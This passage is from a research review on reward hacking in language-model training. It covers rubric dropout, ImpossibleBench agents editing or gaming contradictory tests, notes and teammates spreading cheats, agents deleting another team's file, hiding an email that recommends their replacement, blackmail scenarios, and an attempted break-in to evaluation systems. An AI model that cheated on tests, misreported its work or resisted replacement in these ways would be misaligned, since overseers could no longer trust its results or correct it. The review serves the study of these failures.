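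The effect also depends on the subject. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewriting mattered more there. In creative and practical writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. A weighted sum is most dangerous when a model can satisfy many criteria just by mentioning things, as in the medical rubrics.

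A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave all these scores. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could bias the scores towards that method. That wouldn't explain the gain from using one overall score, because that method used the original checklist. A second judge from another company also scored grouping higher than the sum, by 7.9 points.

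### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric rewards the same things at every training step. Many rubrics include a criterion such as "well organised", so a policy that finds a template to satisfy it can reuse the template across prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by removing a random part of each rubric at every step. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

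The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to train Qwen3 models. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to benchmark questions it hadn't trained on. With a fixed medical rubric, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8B model.

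| Subject | Criteria in each step | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | All | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medicine | About half | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Science | All | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science | About half | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

The absolute size of the gap means little, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Comparing runs is more informative, but almost every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B model in medicine, where two runs that dropped about half the criteria differed by 3.1 points, scoring 26.2% and 23.1%. The run with the fixed rubric scored 23.2%. The 1.9-point gain for the 8B model in medicine could therefore be noise. The evidence in science is better, since dropping half the criteria helped at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

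Dropout doesn't change what the reward favours on average. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, an answer's average lead over the others shrinks by a factor of 1 − f, and the training algorithm then rescales it. What changes is the noise. The variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × the sum of the squared contributions of each criterion

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, dropout reduces both leads to 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the single-criterion lead and only 1.6 for the broad one. Dropout may therefore slow a policy more when it is learning to exploit one criterion than when it is improving in general. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

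The same calculation shows that dropout can't catch an answer that fools the judge on every criterion, because that answer gets full marks whichever criteria remain. Dropout also can't make up for a quality that the full rubric omits. These limits fit the results in science, where the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

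Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria restate one requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still earns reward for meeting that requirement. Dropping the three as a block removes the requirement half the time. Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the largest gain came from the 4B medical runs, where an earlier pair of runs had the opposite result (25.1% for block dropout and 26.2% for independent dropout).

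### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can be compared directly because they share a model, a set of questions and a judge. One variant kept the weighted sum but added a criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did from grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two changes work well together. Part of the gain from the new criterion is built in, because it rewards nearly what the physicians' criteria measure. The result still supports the prediction that a target does less damage when it omits fewer of the qualities that compete with the measured ones.

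The size of these gains can't be compared with the size of those from dropout. Both studies trained Qwen3 on medical rubrics and used questions from HealthBench, but the subsets, criteria and judges were different. Both also tried giving some criteria more weight, and neither found an improvement. Tripling the weight of critical criteria changed appropriateness from 26.0 to 25.3. Yang and colleagues favoured the criteria that best separated the current answers, which changed the stronger judge's score from 28.2% to 27.0%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to expect much from adjusting weights.

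In the mathematics experiment, a policy that earns reward for a single brace has stopped doing the task, whereas the medical models still gave advice, though it was worse. So removing false acceptances of empty answers is probably more urgent than improving how the criteria combine.

### Features without a controlled test

The most important missing experiment would vary the form of the specification while keeping the task the same. For example, researchers could train the same model to write sorting functions against a list of examples, an invariant, a formal statement, a rubric and a reward model, then compare the results on one set of hidden tests. The experiments above only compare rules with models or one rubric with another, so any ranking of all five forms has to rely on evidence from different tasks.

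Several other features have only indirect support:

- **A second, independent checker.** Reward-model ensembles have had controlled tests, but provers trained against one proof checker and against two have not had a comparable one. Independent proof checkers have caught known exploits, which doesn't show how a prover would adapt to them during training.
- **Repairs during training.** Rubric Dropout resamples a fixed set of criteria. The Qwen Team kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to its monitor's list, but compared training with and without the monitor, not a growing list with a frozen one.
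- **Fresh inputs.** Property tests with new random inputs should stop a policy from memorising answers. A direct test would use the same property as the reward in two long runs, one with fixed inputs and one with new inputs at every step.
- **Isolation of the checker.** Many access failures would be impossible if the agent couldn't reach the tests or the scoring code. The studies of such failures mostly add monitoring or several protections at once, so they don't show how much isolation contributes alone.

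## Do stronger optimizers break targets that held against weaker ones?

Those experiments changed the target and kept the model roughly the same. Developers often do the reverse and may keep the same tests or judge for months while the models they train get stronger.

A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating, but it also finds exploits that a weaker model would miss. Suppose a model first tries each task honestly and succeeds with probability h. When it fails, it finds and uses an exploit with probability q. It therefore games a fraction (1 − h)q of the tasks. The table uses invented numbers for two models.

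| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success on solvable tasks (h) | 30% | 90% |
| Exploits after an honest failure (q) | 10% | 50% |
| Solvable tasks gamed | 7% | 5% |
| Exploits among passes on solvable tasks | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable tasks gamed | 10% | 50% |

On solvable tasks, the stronger model games less overall if its failure rate falls by a larger factor than q rises. Here failures fall sevenfold and q rises fivefold, so the stronger model games less. On unsolvable tasks, h is zero for both models, so the amount of gaming depends only on q. Stronger models' smaller gaps on SpecBench fit the solvable case. But if some exploit earns a higher graded score than honest work, even a model that can solve the task gains by cheating.

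Unsolvable tasks also matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the tasks that remain unsolved. *The Verification Horizon* reports that coding tasks that an internal Qwen model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. Removing such tasks from training improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

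### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured gaming on coding tasks with no honest solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In one version, a single expected value is wrong, so a test that f(2) equals 4 might become a test that f(2) equals 5. In the conflicting version, the suite contains both the original test and the altered one. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that the original fix or the unchanged program could pass, which left 349 tasks.

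Agents could read and edit the tests. The prompt told them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had violated the task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where agents wrote a single function without tools. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, but Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

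Some of the cheats took skill. When a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its calls so it could return a different answer the second time. Models also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs to understand the code even to cheat, which would make skill at honest work useful for cheating too.

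But the same models cheated far less when the researchers changed the instructions or let them stop. All the rates in this table are for conflicting tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
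| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero for the models tried, but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised a particular test. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

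GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time in one set of runs and 1% in another, with the same ability and the same tests, so q depends on a model's tendency to cheat as well as its skill. A prompt can reduce that tendency during use, but a training run that rewarded every pass would still reinforce the remaining 1%.

### Notes and teammates

Newer Claude models still cheat on these tasks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) reran 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks with the benchmark's strict prompt. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs, and Fable 5 in 18%. These lower rates aren't clear evidence of an improvement on Opus 4.1's 50%, because the new runs had a limit of 300 messages and Liang and colleagues counted every run that reached it as not cheating.

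The researchers then tested the effect of experience. Each agent first worked through ten sessions in which a test was out of date and updating it was the right fix. The agent kept notes for later sessions, and these notes often included a rule to update the test whenever it conflicted with the code. The researchers gave the agent these notes before the impossible tasks.

| Model | Rise in cheating, all runs | Cheating in finished runs, no notes | Cheating in finished runs, with notes |
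|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4 points | 60% | 60% |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 points | 30% | 49% |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 points | 88% | 95% |
| Opus 4.8 | 45 points | 60% | 95% |
| Fable 5 | 1 point | 22% | 34% |

Over all runs, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% without notes to 74% with them. Dividing these figures by the rates for finished runs implies that the model finished about 48% of its runs without notes and 78% with them, so part of the rise came from runs that would otherwise have reached the message limit. Fable 5 instead finished fewer runs with notes (roughly 56%, down from 82%), which hid an increase in cheating among its finished runs.

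Liang and colleagues conclude that notes increase cheating more in stronger Sonnet and Opus models. Across all runs, cheating did rise more in the newer model of each family, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, and Fable 5, the strongest model, doesn't fit it.

Agents can also learn exploits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A group of agents may therefore break a target that would hold against most of its members working alone, since only one of them has to find the exploit.

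### What reinforcement learning changes

Training changes the model itself, while notes and teammates affect how it uses the abilities and habits it already has. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings, five of them outside coding. In these, for example, a sales agent could reach its quota by logging an invalid sale, a customer-service agent could withhold its rating link from angry customers, and an email assistant could hide a message recommending its replacement. Every frontier model gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

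The researchers also compared four open models with versions given reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by a relative 32% to 170%. The relative increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training included many coding tasks. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

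Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether gaming grows smoothly during training or jumps at certain points. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found jumps in much smaller agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their traffic simulations, the agent was meant to keep journeys short but was rewarded for average speed. Once its neural network passed a certain size, the agent's cars stopped on a slip road and kept other cars from joining the motorway. Suppose nine cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second while one waits on the slip road. The average speed is 27, compared with 20 if all ten slow to 20 so that the last car can merge. Blocking the slip road therefore gives a higher reward, even though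 the waiting car never completes its journey.

A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have thought this target was safe. The agents were simple by current standards, so the result is better evidence that sudden failures can happen than of how often they happen in language models. In a more recent example, the LongCat prover suddenly started cheating.

Reinforcement learning may also make a model pay more attention to its grader. This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by training copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the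 other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

The researchers did this with two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore changed the rate by 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 78 points at the late one.

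Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late checkpoint was simply more responsive to any document, using coding style choices such as whether to use double quotes. The grader's influence rose over training, while that of other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed flat or changed comparatively little when the documents set them against each other. This makes general responsiveness a less likely explanation, although the strength of the trend varied between tests and all the checkpoints came from one run.

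If later models act on what they believe about the grader, a target could fail faster than we would expect from its record. A model without such beliefs has to find an exploit by chance and be rewarded for it before it uses the exploit regularly, but a model that already tries to satisfy the grader may use an exploit as soon as it learns that the grader accepts it.

### One set of tests, many models

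The security startup Gray Swan runs many models on the same scenarios, so its results show how much models differ when the target stays fixed. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

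Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly 80 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Since the scenarios were the same, this spread must come from the models and the settings they ran with. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is almost no evidence that the scenarios resist gaming, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs on them. A developer testing a target should therefore look at the highest rate any model reaches. Even that rate may be too low, because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so these models probably haven't trained on them. A model that rarely cheats in the test could still learn to cheat if training rewarded the same exploits.

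Capability doesn't seem to explain differences of this kind. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model analysed tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI thinks training methods, including alignment training, account for much of the variation. Good behaviour on one set of tests also may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a close relative of Gray Swan's best performer, carried out forbidden attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

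A stronger model can do more damage even if it cheats at the same rate. A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

### Do fixed rewards expire?

*The Verification Horizon* makes the broadest claim about stronger optimizers, that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its best evidence is the Qwen Team's unmonitored coding run, in which passes without detected shortcuts fell sharply late in training. On the three benchmarks, 38% of the resulting model's runs triggered the monitor, compared with 1.3% for the model trained with monitoring.

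This shows that a reward can lose its value within a single run, but not that every fixed reward will. Larger models also do not always exploit a weak checker more. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the smallest policy exploited it about as much as the larger ones did.

The Qwen Team also supports its claim with two theorems. The first, by Skalse and colleagues, is that nearly every imperfect reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly. It doesn't show that a stronger optimizer will end up with the worse policy of such a pair. The second is Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour meets a given requirement.

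Rice's theorem doesn't make a proof checker easy to game, because the checker never has to decide whether a program is correct. The optimizer must supply a proof, and the checker only confirms its steps. The checker rejects any program without a valid proof, even a correct one. The theorem therefore limits how many correct programs can be accepted, but it gives no reason to expect that incorrect ones will pass.

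A reward can also stop working when the model isn't gaming it. Under GRPO, for example, if every answer to a problem passes, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. This will happen with a proof checker and a fixed list of theorems once the model can prove them all. The developer then needs harder theorems but can keep the same checker.

Flawed theorem statements become a bigger problem as provers improve because a stronger prover is more likely to find the unintended proof, but correct statements don't become easier to game.

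The checker's code can fail against stronger optimizers, as the AI-found kernel bugs of 2026 showed. But its developers are repairing it to match a written set of logical rules. If those rules are consistent and the code follows them exactly, no prover can get a false theorem accepted, however capable it is. The Qwen Team has no equivalent rules to repair its monitor against, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts a software engineer would reject.

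Nobody knows how many bugs remain in Lean's kernel, so for now its developers have to keep updating it, much as the Qwen Team updates its monitor.

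## Can the forms that resist gaming express what people want?

Lean's developers can repair its kernel because they know exactly what it should accept. Few people can say as precisely what they want from an AI system. A maintainer can ask for a fix that suits the project, and a patient can ask for clear advice, but neither request includes a theorem whose proof a checker could verify.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

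*The Verification Horizon* describes a trade-off between three qualities of a checker. Scalability is whether it can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the verdicts reflect. Robustness is whether they stay faithful on unusual or adversarial inputs and as the optimizer gets stronger. According to the Qwen Team, most checkers have only two of these:

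| Checker | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No | Relatively |
| Language-model judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry for unit tests doesn't fit the team's own definitions. If tests cover only a small part of the intent, an optimizer can game whatever they omit, so their results won't stay faithful to that intent under pressure. This happened in the team's unmonitored coding run. Tests are robust only in the narrower sense that a persuasive comment can't change their results.

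Judges can consider more of the intent than tests do, but they may still misjudge it. For tasks that require a whole program, the Qwen Team built a judging agent that runs the code. It had to choose the best of up to four programs, and revisions to its instructions raised its success rate from 57.9% to 67.4%. A further revision with more detailed rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. But "best" meant the program with the highest unit-test score, so these figures are only weak evidence of how well the agent judges the parts of intent that tests miss.

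Human experts have failed too. For example, they overlooked the error in the formal statement of Erdős problem 124. Their reputation for robustness is also largely untested, because expert review is so expensive that nobody has trained a policy against millions of expert verdicts.

The Qwen Team considers users the most faithful checkers. It collected conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label how the engineers reacted at each of 535,737 points. Training with these labels reached 28.1% on an internal benchmark, versus 14.8% for plain imitation of the conversations, so the feedback contained useful information about intent. But the training used fixed records, and the policy never searched for new replies that users would approve. The result therefore doesn't show how well user approval would hold up under optimization.

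The team's scheme leaves out formal proofs. A proof checker takes little compute and is hard to game, but someone has to write a formal statement that faithfully captures each task.

### Paying for what can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a similar problem in employment, where an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't cover.

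Suppose a teacher spends four hours a week on tested skills and four on untested ones. Each increase in the bonus for test scores adds two hours of tested work and removes one hour of untested work. Students need both, so the value of the teaching is the product of the hours spent on each.

| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
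| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Very large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Test scores would probably keep rising as the bonus in the table grows, but the value peaks at the small bonus. With the very large bonus, the teacher works 50% longer than with no bonus and produces nothing of value.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the employer can measure the first duty exactly, it is

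bonus per unit = V₁ − k·V₂

V₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each unit of measured work displaces. At the small bonus in the table, the formula gives 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so even that bonus is too high. The formula includes the burden on the teacher of working longer, which the table leaves out.

Sometimes the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home contractor whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. If care is essential and the contractor finds both kinds of work equally tiring, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed and none into care. A fixed wage works better if the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide their effort as the client asks.

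The comparison with training is loose because a language model doesn't get tired. The closest equivalent to work done without a bonus is the good behaviour a model already has before reinforcement learning. Stopping early or using a strong KL penalty preserves more of that behaviour, much as a small bonus preserves teaching that tests don't measure. The medical models trained on rubrics fit this pattern, as their answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

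Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. Strong incentives then don't lead the first person to neglect other important work. Similarly, a developer could train one model hard on formal proofs and use another to explain them.

### Contracts with missing terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this result to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for cooperating with other drivers. The designer may therefore do best to reward speed less than they could, so that the weaker signals about cooperation still matter.

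They also compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. The people who write a contract can't foresee every case, and some cases are too expensive to write down or too hard for a court to verify. People who design reward functions have much the same difficulties.

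Contracts still work because laws and customs fill many of the gaps. Suppose a mover is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase appears in the way. The mover walks around it because breaking it would mean paying for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

A fixed penalty for breaking vases wouldn't solve this. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, most people wouldn't care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict whether a community would condemn an action in context, and to count predicted condemnation against the action.

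Language models can now make many such predictions, but they may not act on them. In ImpossibleBench, many agents cheated despite clear instructions not to. Developers could train a model to score predicted disapproval and use the score as a penalty, but the scorer would be another learned reward model that a policy could game.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

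The specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not express everything people want, since other training makes the system useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy the specification completely. This relieves the optimization pressure, because a system that has done so gains nothing by optimizing further.

Excluding harm is still hard, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the user and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to simpler measures of harm. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Plain language interpreted by an opaque AI system is only level 2, while hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties are level 3.

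The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 100 million. The error rate must hold for the actions the system chooses, and a system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may favour situations where the model is wrong.

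In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and can't guarantee physical or social outcomes. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would be far harder. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

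One commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That's fair, but a narrower guarantee covers less. A proof can show that a program checking orders against a list of forbidden sequences never misses an exact match, but it wouldn't show that an unlisted sequence is harmless.

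Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker, because a system can succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, without predicting everything, and its predictions may not be in a form people can audit.

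Omohundro, one of their co-authors, has replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, for example with hardware that provably doesn't leak cryptographic keys. Dickson's objections are much weaker against such goals than against a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone. But someone still has to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof.

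In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the testing library Hypothesis, argues that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant. Adding a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that conventional verified software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, but still wants formal methods to be one approach among several.

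The objection about parameters doesn't apply to every version of the proposal, since a verifier can check a system's outputs without analysing its network. Another option is to turn what the network has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described extracting an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code, then proving in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. He called this a toy example, and few people could write an equally exact specification for good advice.

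Some supporters of formal methods have given up on proofs about the model itself and want to verify the software around it. They would start with login programs, sandboxes and other infrastructure that is easier to specify. A sandbox could also block an AI system's code unless the system proved that the code met a specification written by people. This approach seems the most practical use of proofs here. The specification could still contain errors, and attackers could still use channels the proof doesn't cover, so supporters treat the approach as one layer of defence among several.

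### Reasons in plain language

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic about how much logic can express. A proof may run to hundreds of pages, but a person only has to check that the short formal statement means what they intended. Miranda thinks even love and human values could, in principle, have a formal description. But a formal account of human values would probably be very long, so it would lose much of the advantage of a short statement.

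A specification in plain language can include its purpose. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to make the tests pass "so that users stop losing their files". The reason makes clear that deleting the tests is unacceptable, and it also covers shortcuts the author never thought of. A formal statement that the tests pass doesn't include this information. But the agent has to understand the reason and act on it, which a proof checker does not require.

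Anthropic uses a document of this kind, called a constitution, to describe the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the 20,000-word text shapes Claude during supervised and reinforcement learning. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

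In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching such principles works better than training on examples of good behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data and measured how often each copy did so.

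| Additional training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user had the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Training on this data worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios similar to the test, though the advice data resembled the test much less. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on cases like the test did not improve such audits. A developer who looked only at the original test could have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one.

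The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and the rate was 19% without this step. The experiment therefore doesn't show that just any advice about ethics would work.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given the same later fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their earlier training documents described.

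### Principles under direct optimization

None of these results shows that a plain-language principle is hard to game. In the table's experiments, the model learned by imitating text, and no optimizer searched for answers that a judge would mistake for principled ones. When developers use principles as a reward, something has to judge whether each answer follows them, and a language model in that role could make the same errors as it does with rubrics, such as rewarding an answer for claiming to be honest.

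Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But those training environments targeted harmlessness, so the reward was probably consistent with the principles most of the time. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it, and they say developers also need rewards consistent with the constitution.

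A more direct test would teach the principles to only one of two copies of a model, then train both on coding tasks with exploitable tests. If the principles only make exploits rarer at the start, the earlier calculation suggests that exploits would stay rare under a pass/fail reward as long as honest solutions were common. It also suggests that under a graded reward that slightly favours exploits, they would still take over, though only under somewhat stronger optimization pressure, so the principles would have to do more than make exploits rare.
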